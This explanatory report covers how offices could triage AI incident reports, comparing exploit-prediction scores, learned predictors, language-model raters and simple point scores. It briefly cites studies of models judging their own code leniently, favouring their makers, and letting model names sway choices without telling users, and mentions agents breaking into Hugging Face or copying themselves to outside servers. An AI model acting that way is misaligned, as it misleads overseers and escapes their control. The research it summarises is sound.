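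The cutoff depends on how much work the user can do. At a cutoff of 0.36, version 3 of EPSS selected 3.5% of all flaws, with a precision of 78.5% and a sensitivity of 67.8%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.088 roughly doubled the number of flaws selected and raised the sensitivity to 82%. Anthropic's security team advises defenders to start with the US government's list of flaws already under attack and then patch everything above an EPSS cutoff of their choice, according to Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*. An office that can investigate 100 reports a month doesn't need a fixed cutoff, because it can take the 100 with the highest scores.

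EPSS doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do. In 2019 Jacobs and colleagues warned against multiplying its probability by a CVSS severity score, because CVSS scores are ordinal, like the levels in a risk matrix. They recommended looking at the two numbers side by side.

EPSS recalculates every score daily, because somebody may have published attack code overnight. Less often, the team refits the model, because the relationship between the variables and exploitation changes. The researchers predicted in 2019 that accuracy would decay. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over the two years before version 4 came out. The company released version 5 in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, also from Empirical Security, reports that version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on the same data from May, while a random guess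 would have scored about 0.025. Part of that gain comes from better modelling methods, so it doesn't measure decay alone.

Regular refitting is possible because the sensors detect attackers exploiting about 12,000 flaws every month. The office in the earlier example finds only 12 serious reports a month with its point score.

### AI reports have no sensor

No equivalent of the network of decoy computers records whether a reported AI hazard later caused harm. The nearest substitute is the public databases. The AI Incident Database has thousands of reports, but they all describe alleged harms or near harms. A predictor also needs reports that came to nothing, so that it can learn what distinguishes the two kinds.

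The entries are also a skewed sample. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only information that was published or volunteered, while developers can collect much fuller data on their own systems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that harms are systematically underreported and that some entries describe no single event, such as stories that combine several cases. Designers would also struggle with the variables, because reports have no standard content. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also lists how to balance fixed categories against free text as an unsolved problem.

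Even perfectly tracked outcomes can be misleading labels, because investigators act on what they find. Suppose the office reads a warning about a medical chatbot, the company fixes the chatbot, and no patient dies. A label based on deaths would mark the report as a false alarm, and a model trained on that label would rank similar warnings lower. The label therefore has to be a person's judgment of how serious the case would have been without intervention. Investigators may disagree about that, as security analysts do about CVSS scores.

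### Only opened reports get a verdict

The office opens 100 of its 1,000 monthly reports. After a year it has verdicts on 1,200 reports, of which 144 (12%) were serious, and none on the other 10,800, of which 96 (0.9%) were serious. If the office trains a model on the opened reports alone, the training data leave out the kinds of report that the point score ranks low. If the office assumes that unopened reports were harmless, it mislabels 40% of the year's serious cases.

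An office learns whether a report was serious only if someone opens it, which is an example of what researchers call the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge released them. The paper's method for testing a model despite this problem, called contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. For reports, it would work roughly like this. Two reviewers receive similar reports at random, and one opens 15% of them while the other opens 10%. The model ranks the reports that the first reviewer opened and discards the lowest until those left make up 10% of all the reports that reviewer received. Every remaining report has a verdict, so the office can compare the number of serious cases among them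 with the number the second reviewer found. But the test can't show whether the model would have caught serious reports that the first reviewer never opened.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies a queue much like the office's, at a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that received over 15,000 calls a year. Staff decided which calls to investigate, and only the investigated calls have a recorded outcome, which is whether the child was later removed from home. A model trained on those calls estimates the risk for calls that a human already found worrying, rather than for all calls.

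The standard correction gives more weight to cases that were unlikely to be investigated. If staff investigate one in ten calls of a certain kind, each investigated call counts as ten. This fails when staff never investigate a kind of call, because there is nothing to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead labelled a call harmless if a model of the staff's decisions gave it less than a 5% chance of investigation. On the real data this made almost no difference to accuracy, since staff were rarely that consistent about dismissing calls. It helped a lot in a simulation where staff were correct about every call they confidently dismissed, but the weakness of the model trained without these labels showed up only when the test included the dismissed calls.

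The method assumes that experts are right when they agree. This is reasonable for experienced staff judging familiar cases, but it could be dangerous for AI reports. If every reviewer wrongly dismisses odd messages between software agents as a glitch, the method would train the predictor on their shared mistake.

Retraining can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small proof that is easy to adapt to reports. Suppose all reports are serious, 90% are of kind A and 10% of kind B, and the model has a single weight that raises B's score and lowers A's. If every report were labelled, the best weight would be zero. But if the weight starts even slightly above zero, the office opens only B reports and finds them all serious. Retraining then pushes the weight to its maximum, and the office never opens an A report, although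 the reports have not changed.

This is an extreme example, chosen to show how bad the drift can get, and a less crude model would have more ways to avoid it. The proposed remedy is to train on the unopened cases too, using a pessimistic loss based on upper and lower limits for each case's probability of a positive label. In a simulation of lending, this performed almost as well as training with all the labels. The method works better when the limits are narrower, but an office that knows nothing about its unopened reports has to set them at 0 and 1. Opening a few low-ranked reports at random would give the office information it could use to narrow them.

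### Convenient substitutes for the real outcome

When the right label is hard to get, designers tend to use one that is already in the database. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' medical costs instead of how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, so at the same score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on more than 3.5 million patients, and a new label that combined cost with health cut it by 86% on one measure.

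Giving a predictor more variables doesn't necessarily help. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the same patient data. One used 150 variables, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every capacity they tested, the model with fewer variables found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses.

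The same could happen with AI reports if the label were news coverage, which the OECD already collects. Suppose two companies each had five news stories about failures last year, but journalists watch the first company much more closely. The first company probably had fewer real failures, because a larger share of them became news. It will also get more coverage next year. Adding a variable for press attention would therefore improve predictions of coverage but worsen predictions of harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, dropping a variable improves predictions of the real outcome if, given the other variables, it is related to the substitute label and the real outcome in opposite directions. To check whether this condition holds, the office would need the real outcome for at least a small sample.

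A company's own past decisions can be wrong, though they are equally tempting to use as labels. If a model had been trained at the end of 2025 on OpenAI's referrals to the police, its training data would have included the Tumbler Ridge account as a correct example of a case not to refer.

### How far 144 cases go

A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten cases with the outcome per variable. By that rule, the office's 144 serious reports a year would support about 14 variables. The rule counts every variable the designers examine, according to the CHARMS checklist in *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, so examining 100 variables and keeping the best 14 would break it. The checklist also cites a suggestion that a test needs at least 100 cases with the outcome. If the office sets aside 100 of its 144 serious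 reports for testing, the remaining 44 support four variables, about as many as a short point score has.

Flexible models need more cases per variable than logistic regression does. In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) built large artificial populations from the records of three groups of patients with cancer or head injuries, then trained five kinds of model on samples of increasing size. They measured how much better each model performed on its training data than on new patients. Logistic regression became stable at about 20 to 50 cases per variable, which would allow the office between two and seven variables. Random forests, which average many decision trees, still looked too good on their training data with more than 200 cases per variable, and neural networks and support vector machines were also unstable.

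However, the random forests in that study did about as well as the regressions on new patients, so the main danger was believing their training scores. The study also didn't test boosted trees. The rule of ten is itself rough, as the title of *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models is not simply related to events per variable* indicates. EPSS version 1 had 58 exploited flaws for each of its 16 variables but only about 0.25 for each of the 3,587 candidate variables, and it was still fairly well calibrated. Even so, 144 cases can't be expected to support anything close to 1,477 variables. At ten cases per variable, the office would have to collect reports for over a century.

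### Failures with no precedent

While the office waits for more cases, the old ones go out of date. Ten years of reports would give it 1,440 serious cases, mostly about systems that nobody uses any more. The EPSS team trained version 3 on six months, one year, two years and three years of history, and the extra years didn't help. A predictor trained on AI reports up to the end of 2025 would have had little relevant training data when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the next summer.

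Training a predictor to recognize catastrophes is even harder. The EPSS team dropped every variable that had never occurred with an exploited flaw. This was good statistical practice, because a regression can't estimate a sensible weight for such a variable and would keep lowering it until the variable counted as proof of safety. Applied to AI reports, the same step would delete a question such as "Did the model help someone make a biological weapon?" if no past report with a yes had ended in a serious verdict. Dropping variables that occur in under 1% of cases would probably delete the question even if some had.

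A record with no catastrophes can also leave room for a serious risk. If the office has investigated 1,200 reports and found no catastrophe, it can be 95% confident only that the rate among such reports is below about 1 in 400. If a catastrophe is a thousand times worse than an ordinary serious case, a rate just under that limit would still justify putting these reports near the top of the queue. Designers have to set the priority for these reports themselves, as they would in a checklist.

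### What pretrained language models change

A language model has already learned from a large amount of general text before it sees a report, so developers can train it further on only a few hundred labelled reports. They can also use it to turn each report into a list of numbers and fit a small regression on those. The rule of ten doesn't apply in any simple way, since the model's developers estimated most of its weights from other data. A language model can also read a rambling email and fill in the answers to a point score's questions. The EPSS team similarly used a smaller neural network to estimate the CVSS version 3 answers for 73,327 older flaws that lacked them. The network got the entire set of answers right about 75% of the time. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a method for linking new reports to existing entries in the AI Incident Database by meaning, which would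 stop multiple accounts of one event from taking separate places in a queue.

None of this provides a verdict on the reports that nobody opened. A language model trained on the opened reports has the same gaps as those reports, and one trained to predict press coverage learns to predict only that. D'Amour (2025) discusses the same obstacle in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. The data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

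A model pretrained on text that includes the news of February 2026 may recognize the Tumbler Ridge account from a report written eight months earlier and rank it first. That ranking would not show how well the model would have done at the time. The office can avoid this problem by testing only on reports that arrived after the model's training data ended. If they ended six months ago, the office has about 72 serious cases to test on, fewer than the 100 the checklist suggests.

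## Language models that rate reports against a written scale

An office with no labelled cases can still have a language model rate each report against a written scale. The office can publish the scale and the instructions, as it would a point score, but nobody can recompute the model's rating by hand. Someone who disagrees with a rating can only read the model's explanation, which may not describe what produced the rating.

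Researchers already use this method on AI incidents. The best-documented example is MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

### From raw report to severity rating

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described the original pipeline, which called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. One call gave the model the raw reports and asked it to summarize the incident, list the harms, and classify the incident by type of risk and by cause. The other asked it to rate how severe each harm was, and gave it only the list of harms because Mylius had found that commentary in the reports led to wrong ratings. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision and a confidence rating that reflected how much information the reports contained.

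The severity scale adapts a taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It now has 13 types of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Mylius did not claim that a given level means the same thing for every type, but the tracker's website has a preset filter that sorts incidents by their highest score, most severe first, so a 4 for privacy ranks equally with a 4 for physical harm. The scale also shares a weakness with the reporting laws, because "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The hospital chatbot's tenfold overdose, which the nurse caught, would therefore probably get the lowest rating for physical harm.

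The reason to use language models is that they can rate reports faster than people can. Under CSET's procedure, two people classified every incident independently and others reviewed their work. By 2024 only 214 incidents had these classifications, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). But Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that the language model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents, and much further off for a few.

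### Quadratic weighted kappa

A good test of a rater should penalize large disagreements more than small ones, so researchers usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. Suppose two reviewers rate ten invented incidents on a four-level scale.

| Incident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
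| Reviewer B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The average squared difference is 0.7. To see what chance would produce, compare each of A's ratings with every one of B's, which makes 100 pairs. Their average squared difference is 1.9. Then

kappa = 1 − (observed difference ÷ chance difference) = 1 − 0.7/1.9 = 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. With only ten incidents, kappa is sensitive to a single rating. If reviewer B had rated the last incident 3 instead of 2, kappa would have been 0.79.

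### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the first structured test of the tracker. The researchers chose ten incidents, one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and an extra one from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the raw reports and classified each incident using the instructions given to the models. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels. Eight models classified the same incidents, and the researchers compared their answers with the consensus.

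The baseline was the reviewers' agreement with each other before the discussion. Kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk level, which runs from minimal to unacceptable. The categories in the other three taxonomies have no natural order, so the researchers counted exact matches.

| Taxonomy | Choices | Models under the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 5 levels for each of 10 types of harm | Several matched or beat the reviewers |
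| EU risk level | 4 levels | Four of the eight scored below zero |
| Cause | 3 ratings per incident | All eight beat the reviewers comfortably |
| Domain | 7 categories | Most were close to the reviewers |
| Subdomain | 24 categories | The weaker ones fell short by about one incident |

The four models that did worse than chance on EU risk level were Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers asked Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where it had led them away from the consensus, and to suggest clarifications to the prompt. They tried its five suggestions one at a time and then together. With all five in the prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

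That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers revised the prompt on the same ten incidents they used to score it. They also picked the best combination from eight models and several prompts, which favours combinations that scored well by chance. In the taxonomies with one rating per incident, one changed answer moves the exact-match score by ten percentage points. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study and will hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check the revised prompt.

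The baseline is also slightly too easy to beat. The pilot compared the two reviewers with each other but compared the models with the reviewers' consensus, which should be less noisy than either person's ratings. If the consensus were a simple average and kappa behaved like a correlation, a model as good as one reviewer would score about 0.38 on severity, not 0.31. The pilot also covered only ten types of harm, without the three that the tracker has added (psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation), although psychological harm is central to many complaints about chatbots.

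### The same rating twice

A model can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same classification 94% of the time on average across the taxonomies. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%, even though it was one of the three models that beat the severity baseline most clearly. With that much variation, whether a borderline report gets investigated could depend on which run the office used. Taking the median rating from several runs would help.

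A model can also be consistently wrong. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared human raters with nine language models on a ten-item scale for hateful comments, and the models agreed with each other more than the humans did on nine of the ten items. The models may agree partly because they were trained similarly, in which case a vote among several of them would repeat a shared error. If every model rates an unfamiliar kind of report as trivial, all such reports go to the bottom of the queue, whereas a varied group of people would probably catch some of them.

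### What a kappa of 0.31 means for other methods

The disagreement between the two reviewers affects any method that uses a person's severity ratings, not only model raters. Suppose each reviewer rates the same 100 reports, giving eight of them a 3 and the rest a 1, but only three reports get a 3 from both. The reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 reports, and kappa is 0.32. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) notes that researchers who study essay marking warn that kappa can mislead when most scores are the same. For triage, though, the low kappa is more useful than the 90% agreement, because an office that investigated only the reports the first reviewer rated 3 would miss five of the eight that the second reviewer rated 3.

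CVSS users often disagree on the answers to its questions. A point score with a question about severity would have the same problem, and a learned predictor would have noisy labels. If both reviewers are equally good and make independent errors, a kappa of 0.31 implies that each one's ratings have a correlation of about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31) with the true severity. Even a predictor that always gave the true severity would therefore look mediocre when tested against one reviewer's labels. By the standard formula, it would take the average of about nine reviewers' ratings to reach a reliability of 0.8.

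All of this depends on one pair of people, and another pair might have agreed much more or much less. In medicine, *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* had eight clinicians sort 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk. Their kappas against the reference answer ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Five of the eleven models matched or beat the clinicians' pooled score of 0.52, but that score is far below the best clinician's 0.93.

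Raters agree more when the question is more concrete. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) had two people label how organizations responded to AI incidents, and their kappa was 0.76. A language model's kappa with each of them was higher, at 0.84 and 0.88. Mylius also found that severity ratings varied less for harms that people can count. An office could therefore ask how many people were hurt, or how much money people lost, and use a published table to convert the answers to a severity level. That would make part of the rating recomputable again, but it would not help with near misses, where the harm is hypothetical.

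### A trained classifier for software flaws

Software security has enough labels to train a model on severity directly. In *VLAI*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on more than 600,000 descriptions of software flaws to predict which of four CVSS severity levels each flaw would get. It was right 82.8% of the time on test data. The researchers also ran it on recent flaws that had no official score yet, and 85% of its predictions matched the level the flaw later received. Most of the misses were off by one level.

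The 82.8% is probably too high for new flaws. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, note that it comes from a random split, so near-copies of a description can appear in both the training and the test data. They trained on flaws from 2022 and 2023 and tested on those from 2024. Their best model got 69.9% right, while a simple model based on word counts got 67.1%. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's 85% is less affected by this problem, because those flaws had no official scores when the model rated them, but they don't say how many flaws they tested.

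In the same study, a small model with a prompt but no training on CVSS scores chose the right level for 20.8% of 2,000 sampled flaws. Its accuracy rose to 43.5% when the researchers ignored the level it stated and applied the CVSS formula to its answers to the eight questions. For AI reports, it may likewise be better to have the model answer a point score's questions and have ordinary software calculate the total.

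Longer reports do not necessarily help. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 full bug bounty reports. The best prompt got 49.58% of the severity levels right, compared with 39.17% for answering "medium" every time. Every prompted model rated at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The models often treated what a flaw could lead to as something the reporter had shown. Feng and colleagues suggest that ratings run high because one plausible route to disaster justifies a high rating, while a low rating requires ruling out every worse outcome, which reports rarely do. The same reasoning applies to AI risk reports.

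Most of these models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The MIT pilot did not show the same tendency to overestimate, since 57% of the errors on EU risk level were underestimates. But an editor had already screened the pilot's incidents, whereas the reports an office receives would look more like Feng's, including some from people with a reason to exaggerate.

### Severity levels without a language model

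Fixed rules can also assign severity automatically. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* on an AI system that audits company documents. Eight automated checks looked for problems such as missing documents or unusually slow processing. The researchers had given each check a suggested level on a four-level military safety scale, from "catastrophic" to "negligible", and any finding at the top two levels went to a person. Over 220 test runs on synthetic documents, the checks produced 10,453 findings, of which 243 went to a person.

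Like a checklist, these rules are easy to trace, but their results were not necessarily right. Of the 243 escalated findings, 220 came from a fault in the simulator, which had counted hidden files as documents, so only 23 concerned the AI system. The researchers also planted an error in 100 sets of documents, and the checks produced the same pattern of findings with and without the errors. The 97.7% cut in workload is therefore weak evidence of good triage if the errors that matter never reach the queue.

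### Reports about the model or its maker

Some reports will be about the model that rates them, or about the company that built it. Opus 4.6, the strongest candidate in the MIT pilot, would have to rate incidents that involve Claude.

The clearest danger is an agent that rates its own actions within the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models that wrote code and then judged whether it was correct. Their ratings separated working from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99 when they saw the code in a new conversation, but only 0.89 when they rated it in the same response that produced it. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. An office can mostly avoid this by starting a new conversation for each report, but an agent that decides during a task whether to report its own mistake cannot.

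A model's bias towards the company that made it is harder to remove. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own company more favourably, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba did not. The effect was about 0.6 points on a five-point scale for xAI and 0.2 or less for Anthropic and OpenAI. Two reviewers will often differ by more than that, but their differences partly cancel out over many reports, while a bias towards one company does not.

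*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents picked the best of four answers, all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. On a set of mathematics questions, Anthropic's agent chose the answer labelled as an older Claude model 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. The agents never told the user that the names had affected their choices. The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers.

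Hiding names is therefore worth doing, but a report's details often reveal the product, and an investigator needs to know the model and version anyway. A company should at least not use its own model as the only rater of reports about itself. Sending confidential reports to a competitor's model is unattractive, but the office could run another company's open-weight model on its own machines. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one such model, was among the two strongest in the MIT pilot, although Finke and Casper did not test it for loyalty.

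## What medicine and psychology found about rules, models and judgement

An office that stops having a person read and decide on each report needs evidence on how formulas compare with experts and how complex formulas compare with simple ones. People often confuse these comparisons, but evidence that formulas beat experts doesn't show that complex formulas beat simple ones. Many of the formulas that beat experts were simple enough to work out on paper.

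Researchers have made both comparisons many times, but with patients, students, parolees and borrowers rather than AI reports.

### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of offence and the number of earlier ones, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for all of them. Predicting failures is the closer parallel to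 triage, because the office is looking for cases that go wrong.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 comparisons of this kind in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He scored one study for the experts, but another researcher later corrected its statistics. With that correction, the formula matched or beat the experts in every comparison. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reached the same conclusion from nearly 100 studies.

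The largest count is a meta-analysis that Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, and which Grove and Meehl summarize. It pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour, and counted a win for either side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8 (about 6%), and 64 were roughly level. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, even though the experts in most of the studies had all the formula's information and more. The formula never had more information than the experts.

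Grove and his colleagues found nothing obvious in common among the eight exceptions, where experts did better. The experts' experience and training also made little difference.

Most of the formulas used facts or test scores, but a formula can also work with people's impressions. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, psychiatric staff rated patients on 30 items, some as speculative as Freudian character types. The researcher, Wittman, set the weights by judgement. The resulting scale predicted the correct one of five outcome categories for about 81% of the 343 patients, compared with about 45% for the staff's own predictions at a conference. The staff's views may have influenced the recorded outcomes, which would have made their predictions look more accurate.

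Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gave an explanation that fits this result. People are good at knowing what to look for and at recording it, but bad at combining what they find. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. Similarly, in the experiment with CVSS scores, the language model did better when ordinary software combined its answers.

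People are also inconsistent. A formula fitted to an expert's past judgements usually predicts the outcome better than the expert does, because it applies the expert's policy the same way every time. This was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists diagnosing patients, and for all 80 graduate students in a study of predicted grades. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were correct for 74% of the firms, and the formulas fitted to them for 72%. Another psychologist then rescaled the financial ratios, which were badly skewed, and most of the formulas did better than their officers. Using only the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities gave correct predictions for 80%.

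An office could build this kind of formula from its reviewers' past decisions without knowing any outcomes. The formula would remove random day-to-day variation in the decisions but keep any mistake the reviewers make consistently.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known exception to relying on a formula. If a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but a psychologist knows he has just broken his leg, the psychologist should ignore the formula.

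A broken leg justifies overriding the formula because anyone can check it, it nearly settles the question, and it is too rare for the formula to include. Meehl thought psychologists seldom have facts like this and should therefore seldom depart from a good formula. A reviewer's feeling that a reporter sounds sincere is not this kind of fact.

Ignoring broken legs only slightly lowers a formula's average accuracy. If one man in a thousand has one, the formula loses at most 0.1 percentage points. But in triage the rare cases may account for most of the harm. Suppose that one of the office's 20 serious reports this month gives the address of an outside server to which an agent has copied itself. The point score has no question about this and ranks the report 600th. Missing it lowers the month's sensitivity by only five percentage points. But if the harm is a thousand times that of an ordinary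 serious report, the office has missed about 98% of the harm in its queue. The hit rates that Grove and his colleagues pooled count every miss equally, so a formula could have the higher hit rate and still be the worse choice for triage.

Facts that should override a score, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, are probably also more common in AI reports than in the clinical cases he wrote about, because new systems keep failing in ways that no past report described. An office can publish a list of facts that escalate a report whatever its score. The list will contain only what somebody has thought of, so reviewers still need some freedom to move other reports up.

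### Why equal weights lose so little

Dawes called a formula "improper" if its designer had not calculated the best weights from data. The simplest improper formula gives every variable the same weight. He compared this equal-weight formula with human judges and regression in several studies. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, where 1 is perfect.

| Outcome | Judges | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
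|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 variables) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 students, 10 variables) | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors (111 students, 3 variables) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

That row has two figures because two groups of judges predicted the grades. The 0.19 is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the 111 students.

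Regression clearly outperformed equal weights only in the study with the most data, which had 78 patients for each variable. The study of grades had nine students for each variable, too few to estimate good weights. Dawes estimated that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per variable to outperform equal weights.

Equal weights work because most reasonable weightings produce similar scores. Suppose the office asks two questions, X and Y, and puts the answers on scales with the same spread. Suppose also that the best formula is 2X + Y, and that it has a correlation of 0.50 with how serious a report really is. If the office uses X + Y instead, it loses a little. When the answers are unrelated, the correlation between the two formulas is

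(2 + 1) ÷ √(5 × 2) = 0.95

where 3 is their covariance and 5 and 2 are their variances. The correlation of X + Y with seriousness is then 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.47. The same method gives the rest of this table.

| Formula | X and Y unrelated | X and Y correlated at 0.5 | X and Y correlated at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2X + Y (the best) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X + Y | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| X + 2Y | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
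| X − Y | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

When two predictors rise together, they carry much of the same information, so it hardly matters which gets more weight. Even swapping their weights leaves the formula with most of its accuracy. Getting a sign wrong, so that a predictor subtracts points when it should add them or the reverse, is much worse. For most questions about AI reports, but not all, designers know whether an answer should add or subtract points. An anonymous report might deserve fewer points because nobody can question the sender, or more because the sender is an employee with a job to lose.

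The last column shows the difficult case for AI reports. If the most alarming reports tend to have the weakest evidence, severity and evidence are negatively correlated, and the choice of weights matters more than Dawes's examples suggest.

The variables must also have comparable scales. Adding a test score of 750 to a grade average of 3.3 in effect ignores the grades. This may partly explain why Grove and Meehl found unweighted sums of raw scores less accurate than weighted formulas. A point score that added the number of users affected to a few yes/no answers would have the same problem.

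Equal weights can also be used when nobody can measure the outcome. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and each side of the dispute brought ballistics experts to argue for particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, had policymakers decide what mattered (stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders) and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those points alone. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. Whatever the weights, only eight bullets were candidates, because each of the others was worse than one of those eight on at least one point and better on none.

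Regulators could divide the work on AI reports in the same way, with elected or appointed officials choosing the questions and technical staff answering them. But an office can't use the Denver method to check whether it has chosen the right questions.

Dawes's most famous formula predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples in one study, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. The correlation with happiness was 0.40 in a second study and 0.81 in a third. Dawes suspected that the third figure was higher because those couples rated their happiness after doing the counting. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) advises asking couples about their happiness before they do the counting, because one woman filed for divorce after seeing her numbers.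 A triage office has the same problem if investigators see a report's score before they record a verdict, because the score would partly produce the labels that seem to confirm it.

### Rounded rules on 21 data sets

A point score with small whole-number weights falls between equal weights and a full regression. In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) tested their select-regress-round method on 21 public data sets, with tasks such as telling malignant growths from benign ones, approving credit and spotting poisonous mushrooms. Rules with at most five variables and weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUROC of 0.87. Logistic regression with all the variables, about 20 on average, did no better. Random forests with all the variables reached 0.92.

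Suppose the scores of serious and non-serious reports both follow bell curves of the same width. In the office's queue of 1,000 reports, a method with an AUROC of 0.87 would then find about 12 of the 20 serious reports in its top 100, and a method with 0.92 would find about 15. These match the invented figures for the point score and the learned predictor in the earlier example. Finding three more serious reports a month for the same work would be a useful gain, if the predictor can achieve it on AI reports.

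Jung and colleagues explain the small loss by treating the simplification as random noise added to the full regression's scores. If γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group, then

AUROC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the full model) ÷ √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their data γ averaged 0.22, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.88. The noise would have to be as large as the spread of the scores themselves (γ = 1) to lower it to 0.82.

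Although the averages don't show it, all the linear methods did poorly on a set of chess endgames, because a king's position matters only in relation to the other pieces. AI reports may have similar interactions. For example, access to a bank's payment system means little in a report about spelling mistakes but a lot in a report about an agent that ignores instructions. The outcome also occurred in at least 10% of cases in each of the 21 data sets, compared with 2% in the office's queue.

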